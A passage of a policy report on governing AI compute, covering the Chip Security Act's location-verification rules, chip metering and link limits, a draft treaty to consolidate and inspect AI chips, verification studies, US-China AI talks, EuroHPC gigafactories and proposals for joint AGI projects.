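The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips have mechanisms "that implement location verification". A July draft sent to the House Rules Committee used a broader definition that also allowed physical checks. By the end of August, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year and required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification.

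The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provision, which gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) on 28 June keeps the duty and the deadline but changes this qualification.

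The act's definition of a mechanism leaves the department several options:

- Inspectors can periodically audit or count the chips at the approved site.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States can periodically certify that it still has all the chips under its secure control.
- Software can check the location by signal delay.

The department would choose among these options, so it could enforce the act without changing any chips. Rocco says in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from an advocacy group that endorses the bill, that exported chips would have to come with location-verification mechanisms, but the committee's text does not require this. The options help data centres whose networks have no outside connection, since these could not answer a signal from a distant server. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects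 that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, as a serious inspection would have to be. She also considers the deadlines too long, though the department could act sooner.

Exporters would also have to report to BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted. The May 2025 version of the bill also required them to report attempts to tamper with chips, according to the office of Senator Tom Cotton, who sponsored it. That version ordered a study, within a year, of further security mechanisms that the department could make compulsory in later generations of chips. Location data would go to companies, and the government would see it only if there was credible evidence of a problem, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

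The fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which is too strong. Under the clause it quotes, nobody may interpret the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause prevents the Commerce Department from using this act to demand a kill switch, but does not prevent a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

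Nobody outside the negotiations yet knows the exact wording of the final defence bill. The senators managing the bill added the Chip Security Act to their version in July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website. Eastland reported on 4 December that the chip measures had changed only minimally. She describes the act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that it still allows a choice between software and audits.

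If the president signs the bill in December 2026 and the committee's deadline remains, the requirement must be in place by December 2027. It would not apply to chips already abroad unless somebody transferred them. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November may affect how the department applies the act, because it is now harder to argue that location software was not feasible when the act became law.

### Metering, limits on links and joint unlocking

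The Chip Security Act would detect smuggled chips but would not restrict how anyone uses a chip in an approved place, so an agreement to limit large training runs would need further measures. Scher and Thiergart examine how the United States and China could verify such an agreement if each expected the other to try to cheat.

One method is to account for every hour of chip use. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 H100s and that an agreement prohibits training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The data centre has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a prohibited run would use about 7 million of them, so the operator would have to account for more than 14.6 million, or about two thirds, to show that it could not have done one. At full speed, the run would use only 2.8 million, and the operator would have to account for 87 per cent. A cautious inspector would probably insist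 on a share close to the higher figure.

The operator's declarations also need checking. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but Shavit found that such facilities are hard to set up. Inspectors could instead infer the type of job from power use. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a government was disguising the work, though brief access to the code would help.

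A more ambitious way to meter use is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss one such design, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee). The processor could save copies of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job without revealing the contents to an inspector. It could also control which other chips the chip exchanges data with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, the two researchers estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it on millions of chips would take more time and require their owners' cooperation.

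A simpler control is to limit the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could be used to answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but could not easily be combined with other groups to train a large model.

Training a model across several groups usually requires sending far more data than producing text does. If the group produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at 4 bytes each, its output is 0.4 megabytes a second. In standard training across several groups, each group must share its proposed corrections to the model, called gradients, after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the gradients total 200 gigabytes per step. Over a link of 1 megabyte a second, one exchange would take more than two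 days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

Under such a limit, a group of chips could still train models by itself. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Scher and Thiergart also warn that training methods are getting better at spreading work over separate sites. They think engineers could build the limits with small changes to existing technology, but that inspectors would need physical access to make sure the links stayed slow. This makes link limits the most practical of these proposals, provided governments accept inspections.

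Sastry and colleagues discuss joint unlocking, in which chips would run a large job only with a digital permit signed by several parties. If five governments held keys and any three could sign, no government could approve or block a run alone. If all five had to sign, each would have a veto. This would reassure a government that feared the others, but it would also let one member halt everybody's training during an unrelated dispute.

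A chip that needs a permit stops doing large jobs when the permit expires, so joint unlocking is in effect a shared kill switch. Joint unlocking would also need secure hardware on the chips and agreement on who holds the keys. Scher and Thiergart said in 2024 that the great majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before use. They argued that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology.

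### Backdoors and foreign trust

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its owner's control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia denied the allegation and then said its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

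Opponents of the Chip Security Act mainly argue that any mechanism for outside control gives attackers something to exploit, and that location checks may not work reliably on a large scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes both arguments and compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' communications. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial telephone ever used the chip.

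The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip required special hardware and let the government read private messages, while a delay check needs only a software update and reveals nothing about the data on the chip. It adds that modern Nvidia chips can prove their configuration to a remote computer, and that operators already collect much more revealing data, such as power use. Nvidia has said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

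This reply is convincing for a simple location check. Any new software can contain mistakes, but a program that only reads and reports data is much less dangerous than one that can control the chip. The comparison with Clipper is fairer for joint unlocking and for secure processors that control a chip's connections. Both need special hardware and would give someone other than the owner power over the chip. An attacker who stole enough keys or found a flaw in the processor might be able to disable many data centres at once.

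The second argument is that foreign customers may avoid American chips if they think the US government can track or control them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, says that rushing to require unproven features could damage "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports this objection alongside a letter from companies that favour the bill, including GeoComply, whose business is checking the location of online customers.

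The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would help exports, since the United States could sell more chips to countries with a smuggling problem if it could confirm that the chips stayed there. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. A Malaysian company that now needs a licence for every purchase might well accept a location check in return for faster approval. But the act does not promise faster approval, and BIS could require both a licence and a location check.

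China's treatment of the H20 partly supports the industry's fears, because the regulator acted when location tracking was only a proposal. But it is weak evidence about other buyers, because Beijing has also held back the H200 without any tracking law, and buyers in Malaysia or the Emirates have fewer alternatives.

Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds has changed the dispute. The company had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but it now promotes its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, to senators as a "new piece of technology". The software is still consistent with Nvidia's three phrases, because operators install it openly and it cannot disable anything. However, an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips can hardly refuse to run it, and Nvidia will use it to confirm locations during US government inspections.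 Operators have technical control of the software, while Nvidia and, indirectly, the US government decide whether they must run it.

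## Gathering chips in monitored centres under a treaty

Under consolidation, each state gathers its AI chips in a limited number of declared data centres that inspectors can visit. The main argument for this is that inspectors on site have less need to trust the equipment. Monitoring software is only as reliable as the chips and servers that run it, and a government determined to cheat could probably tamper with both.

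*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for gathering chips in monitored centres, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as did Scher and Thiergart's earlier study. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers had learned to build such systems safely, which might take decades.

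### What owners keep

Consolidation determines where chips are kept and who monitors them, but it need not change who owns them. Under the draft, a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, with cameras, tamper-evident equipment and inspectors added. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Confiscation, by contrast, would make the state the owner, and pooling would give several states or organisations joint ownership of the chips or a joint say in who uses them.

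Keeping its chips would only partly help a company that trains leading models, because it could still run existing models for customers but could no longer use the chips for large training runs. Governments could also buy chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with compensation. A state that broke the agreement might have to give up hardware altogether. The draft therefore allows some confiscation but does not depend on it.

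### The American and Chinese council

An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the director-general of a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto a decision by the agency. The agency would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical limits. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

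The Netherlands and Taiwan would have no seat on the council at first, even though ASML and TSMC are based there. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's consensus, so ASML could sell such a machine to a factory in Japan only if the United States and China both agreed. Many governments also do not recognise Taiwan as a state that can sign treaties. As a precedent, the draft cites Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under an agreement that also includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

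Under the November draft, American and Chinese intelligence would keep working alongside the agency. Each of the two governments would run its own verification programme and receive everything the agency learned, unfiltered. This suits two governments that don't trust each other or an outside body, but other members would have to accept that two foreign intelligence services could see all their declarations. A parallel version of the text on the website If Anyone Builds It, named after a 2025 book about the same danger, has the host government and an international agency monitor large data centres.

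### Limits on training

The draft would let developers do training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban anything larger. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times the maximum, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have published the weights of many. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

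To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. A thousand H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in under three hours, so even a modest data centre could generate several applications a day. The agency could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but unless the exemptions covered most of these runs, the need for both approvals would become a serious bottleneck.

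### How states would find and move the chips

The rules on location would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find all such groups on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. The state would also give the agency a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days.

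After that, anyone who wanted to move chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, which would make it harder to hide chips by reporting them as scrapped.

The search would begin with compulsory reporting. Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. Satellite images would show most large sites. Some could be disguised as other industrial sites that use similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. For small clusters, the authorities would rely more on interviews, undercover purchases and offers to buy the chips or subsidise their electricity.

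Officials would look for the largest clusters first. The table compares the planned schedule with the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
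| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule matches the risk quite closely, since officials would register clusters of each size at about the time they could first break the limit. Most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so officials would account for the majority in the first ten days. But the schedule contradicts the treaty's main article, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the ceiling. In the appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year, so a government that followed it would be in breach for more than a year. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative, and negotiators would probably need them.

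For this to work, governments would have to know in advance where the clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents were and have secure buildings ready for the relocated chips. But in December 2026, Malaysia still did not know who was importing Nvidia chips.

Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. The range is so wide that even an honest Chinese government could not easily prove it had found them all. Just 1,000 of them in one building could exceed the training limit in 12 days.

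Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until installation. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's annual production, so that no state could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

### Is a ceiling of 16 H100s too low?

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary servers. The American rule of November 2026 lets Chinese companies rent about 758, or 47 times as many, in a data centre before the data centre's supplier needs a licence.

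The ceiling seems excessive when one considers today's largest training runs, which use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At half of their 16-bit peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so such a run would take

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years

No halt is likely to last that long. One critic of the ceiling argued that models of this size have not caused a catastrophe, so a treaty could safely allow clusters that would need decades to match them. Suppose that a cluster should need 50 years (1.6 × 10^9 seconds) and that better algorithms reduce the necessary computation to a tenth. The ceiling would then be

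5 × 10^25 ÷ (1.6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^14) ≈ 63 H100s

or about eight servers. Many university departments and small companies could then keep their hardware on site.

The draft's ceiling, however, is meant to enforce the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. A run at that limit is 500 times smaller than the largest runs, so 16 H100s would take four years to complete it rather than 2,000. Developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the time to about two years. With 64 H100s, it would take six months. Anyone who accepts the training limit therefore has good reason to accept a ceiling close to 16 H100s.

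The main disagreement is about the limit. Scher and colleagues set it below the size of current leading models because nobody can predict what a given amount of training will produce, and because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in less than six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as today's largest. The same progress would use up the critic's tenfold allowance in about two years.

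The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, to stop this trend. If the ban failed completely, the agency would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years to keep the same protection. After three years, even a single H100 would be too powerful. If the ban worked, there would be less need for such a low limit. The case for a limit of 16 therefore depends on the ban working only partly, which is a reasonable expectation.

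The ceiling of 16 H100s was also chosen for practical reasons. Very few individuals own that many, and someone with a few old games consoles would not exceed it by accident. A lower ceiling would be harder to enforce, because clusters below about 100 chips are already difficult to find. Scher and colleagues nevertheless say that the agency might have to reduce the ceiling to 8.

The ceiling gives much weaker protection against changes to existing models. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of older models, in about 72 days. Someone with two undeclared servers could therefore download a published model and train it beyond the legal limit within three months. The commentary defends the ceiling by comparing it with the other two limits but does not discuss this case.

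The effect on ordinary users will also grow as chips improve. The ceiling equals a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184, and Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the ceiling allows seven B200s but not eight. A laboratory that bought a single eight-chip B200 server would have to put it in a monitored facility.

An owner could also divide a larger stock into permitted groups. Fifty groups of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days if they worked together without losing speed. The draft forbids this by counting chips as one cluster if they work on the same task or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, even if they are in different buildings. It also limits each group's total memory to that of 16 H100s. Inspectors would still have to discover the cooperation. How well training works across many small sites is disputed.

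### What inspectors can check now

Two studies from July 2025 examine how states could verify such an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between checking that declared uses are genuine and checking that there are no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, compares what states could verify today with what they could after five years of serious work. The two studies are not fully independent of each other or of the draft, because Miles Brundage contributed to both studies and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, contributed to the Oxford report.

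Together with the earlier work by Scher and Thiergart, they suggest the following:

| What a state declares | How others could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips in a data centre | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Now |
| That the chips are switched off | Inspectors stay on site | Now |
| That it has no other large data centre | Satellite images, power use and intelligence | Now, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
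| That it has no small hidden clusters | Sales records, interviews and whistleblowers | Now, but with unknown reliability |
| That the chips did only permitted work | New devices attached to the data centre's network | Months to build, a few years to use widely |
| The same, using new features inside the chips | The chips record their own activity | Several years |

The first three checks would be enough for a simple agreement to declare large data centres and keep chips in them. An agreement about what the chips may be used for is much harder to check, because a chip looks the same whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

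Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this with equipment outside the chip. Networking devices that both sides have inspected would compute a hash of all the data passing between the chips. The chips' owner would later encrypt the original data and send it to a neutral data centre that the two sides had built and secured together. Software there would check the data much as in Shavit's trusted cluster, but an owner would find it harder to leave out a job because the hashes would come from jointly inspected equipment.

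Several months of concentrated work might be enough to design and build such devices, because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine. The neutral data centre is a bigger obstacle because it would hold the most valuable secrets of both countries' AI industries, and nobody has yet shown how to protect it from the governments that would run it.

Some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, which lets a chip prove what code it ran without revealing the data. This could be available sooner than new features, but it would require China to trust an American chip designer that it has accused of building backdoors. New features would raise the same problem, and chips containing them would then take years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock.

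In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues are looking for methods that protect military and commercial secrets even when training is spread over many sites, while the draft agreement relies at first on cruder methods, such as permanent inspectors and slow connections between chips.

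If these methods did not give enough assurance, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off. An early agreement could therefore be much more disruptive than a later one. If inspectors had to choose between trusting a data centre and closing it, many AI services might stop until better equipment arrived. A government that might want such a treaty in five years would have good reason to pay for the research now.

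Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, but they deal with an easier problem. Their methods are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, whereas 1,000 H100s could break the draft's limit in under two weeks. They expect that violators could evade technical checks until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they were.

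Under the draft, a state that suspected another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must approve by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Baker and colleagues point out that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would put pressure on the host but would not give inspectors access.

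The host must also approve the inspectors, and the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 per country each year. Visits to aluminium smelters could quickly use up this allowance unless the host agreed to more. These restrictions protect secrets and prevent harassment, and a major power would probably not sign without them. They would also give the two governments most able to cheat the most control over inspections.

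### States that refuse or leave

Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to states outside the agreement, except in unusual cases. They would also need the agency's permission to sell other advanced chips to those states. The draft defines "advanced" as made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country that stayed out might therefore have trouble obtaining many other chips as well as AI hardware.

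Companies from a non-member country could still rent monitored chips in member states, although Scher and colleagues say that members could prohibit this too. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Access to chips would be a strong reason for most countries to join.

If a state went ahead with forbidden development, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks on data centres, seizure of chips and military strikes. These would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the council would review them. Other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

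The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country outside the agreement that trained a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3 could therefore meet the first condition for an attack, whatever it wanted the model for. The proportionality requirement should rule out a strike, but the attacking state would judge that first, and the council's review could come after the damage.

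Scher and colleagues argue that explicit rules make force less likely, because governments would know in advance what might provoke it. They note that states already use force this way without such a treaty, citing the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons, so in practice the threat of force would mainly constrain weaker states.

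A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A smaller country that complied could not quickly start a large training run after leaving. The United States and China seem unlikely to comply, because a government that thought its supreme interests required it to leave would hardly give up its hardware first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as shutdown switches that the two countries could use on each other's chips, or moving important hardware to third countries. They left these out of the draft in favour of minimal deterrents.

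### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The AI talks between the United States and China in 2026 have been far more modest. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington in late September to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called this dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

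The White House did not say when the incident channel would open. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two sides had also not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. China's foreign ministry also announced the channel and the November dialogue, as part of an eight-point consensus that dealt largely with trade (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). None of these reports mentions a commitment to count chips, limit training or admit inspectors.

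The channel could still be useful preparation. Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the measures governments could take before any treaty. If a data centre in one country launched a cyberattack by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. A hotline requires much less trust than an inspection, because each government decides what to tell the other.

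Xi said that AI should remain "under human control", which is at least compatible with limits on its development. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", estimated its lead over China at a year or more and said he did not want to open American AI to China. The draft would require him to slow development and open American AI to China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept it because they consider the race more dangerous.

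China would gain more from the draft's rules on trade. Semiconductor controls were still in dispute between the two countries at the time of the summit, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Under the agreement, approval would be presumed for sales of AI chips to China, so the United States would have to abandon most of the export restrictions it has built up since 2022. In return, Beijing would have to let American inspectors into its data centres.

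## Pooled computing and shared authorities

Under the 2025 draft agreement, most companies would keep their own chips, whereas states that pool computing own or allocate it jointly. States can pool to gain access to machines that none of them could afford alone, and each member can still buy more chips of its own. States could also pool for control, by allowing only a joint project to build the largest models.

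Europe already pools computing to provide access to it, but pooling as a means of control has only been proposed. Such a scheme would also need registers, export controls and inspections, because a joint project could not keep its monopoly if someone could secretly gather enough chips elsewhere.

### EuroHPC and its AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a European Union body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with participating states. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), by July 2026 it had twelve supercomputers and was helping to set up 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies computing time and technical help. Thirteen smaller outposts support small firms free of charge.

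EuroHPC can own an AI factory's supercomputer while a separate operator runs it, as is planned for the machine at the Technical University in Vienna (EuroHPC JU, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT”*, 2026). EU rules give the EU a share of the time on such machines in proportion to its share of the cost, and the host country and its partners use the rest. Researchers and companies apply for the EU's share through open calls.

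The planned "AI gigafactories" are much larger and follow a different model. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites consortia to build and operate them. EuroHPC and several states will jointly buy computing time, so the public pool will consist of hours rather than chips. Eighteen states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

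The tender has one lot for medium-sized sites and one for large sites, and each site would grow in two phases. The chip numbers are multiples of 25,000, which Agence Europe gives as the number of processors in Europe's most powerful AI factory.

| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |
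| Chips per site, phase one | 25,000 | about 50,000 |
| Chips per site, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |

If EuroHPC chose all seven projects, the EU would pay €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. The participating states would match this, bringing public funding to the advertised €10 billion, and private investors would add at least €20 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only the EU's first €1 billion is firm. The rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments have not yet agreed.

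The seven sites would eventually hold at least 600,000 chips, so the €30 billion comes to at most €50,000 a chip. That also has to cover buildings and networks, and a single AI chip can retail for more than $40,000.

These numbers are modest by the standards of private companies. The cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia is bigger than Europe's most powerful AI factory. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the leading models of about 2025 would need a cluster of 100,000 H100s and the next generation about a million. A large gigafactory filled with B200s would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, and all seven gigafactories together would have about 1.4 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an average of almost 3 million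 each at the end of 2025.

The gigafactories are also late. The first deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. EuroHPC had received none by 22 October and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In early November it extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU (2026)). It kept the 3 December deadline for large sites, but a later article, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, reports an extension to 30 December.

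Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the November delay very regrettable but said the member states had asked for it (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). The Commission had expected four or five interested groups but received 77 early proposals. Several serious consortia are still preparing bids. Telefónica leads one that includes the Spanish government and the bank Santander, and Telia and Nokia want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

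Some potential bidders doubt that they would find enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews, reports that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training models and running them, but the people interviewed put actual demand at 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. They also complained that public money would pay only for chips, not for buildings, staff or electricity.

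Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that even a successful programme would leave Europe dependent on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, but the US government could still restrict the supply. Under the Diffusion Rule, a medium-sized site in Poland with 75,000 B200s would have used more than three times the country's cap unless its operator had special authorisation. EuroHPC gives its members more computing power but no control over the chip supply, and it does not prohibit anyone from building a larger cluster elsewhere.

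### Three plans for a joint developer

Plans to pool computing for control usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single world facility. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research organisation Forethought calls work in progress, proposes a company-like body owned mostly by democracies. Belfield describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies.

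| | MAGIC | Forethought's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state; the US and China might lead | Nine founding states, then other states and companies | The US, its democratic allies and leading companies |
| Decisions | No voting rule | Votes by equity, with 52 per cent for the US | The US government, after consulting the others |
| Ownership | Left open; members share the benefits | Members hold equity, and the organisation owns the models | States and companies invest jointly |
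| Location | One site in a neutral country | Half the computing power in the US, half in other founding states | The US |
| Security | Isolated network, vetted staff, secrecy agreements | Models split between founders; kill switches | US security agencies |
| Forbidden outside | Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Runs above 10^27 FLOP without approval | Nothing, but the project gets the newest chips first |

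MAGIC is the strictest plan. Signatory states would order cloud companies to block any large training run outside MAGIC's facility, and would refuse to sell AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The plan bans these runs, rather than relying on tests of finished models, because a model might acquire dangerous abilities during training. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue as before. Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that are equally capable but provably safe. They would build more powerful models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait.

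Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would accept this. They also give no voting rule, which is a serious gap because somebody has to decide when a design is safe enough to extend. In *Taking control* (2023), which also advocates MAGIC, world leaders and AI experts make this judgement together, but they could easily disagree. The limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the 2025 draft agreement, is also out of date, because MAGIC would now have to begin by outlawing work that many companies do routinely.

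Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher, and about twice the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Developers could continue at today's scale, but anyone exceeding the limit would need permission and would have to show that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise do.

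The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan matters more to that chain than any of them, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

Belfield's partnership would include Taiwan and exclude China. It would begin by committing in advance to buy the next generation of chips, and would use them to train one leading model as a trial. If the trial went well, it would do the same with each new generation, every one or two years. Eventually chip companies would sell their newest products to the partnership first, or exclusively, and private developers would join it or work with smaller models. Older chips would pass to licensed companies in member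 states.

This avoids a ban, but it would take effect slowly. The big American cloud and internet companies could keep training large models for years with the chips they already own, so the partnership would need their cooperation. This is one reason Belfield wants them as partners and expects them to make a profit.

### How much say the allies would have

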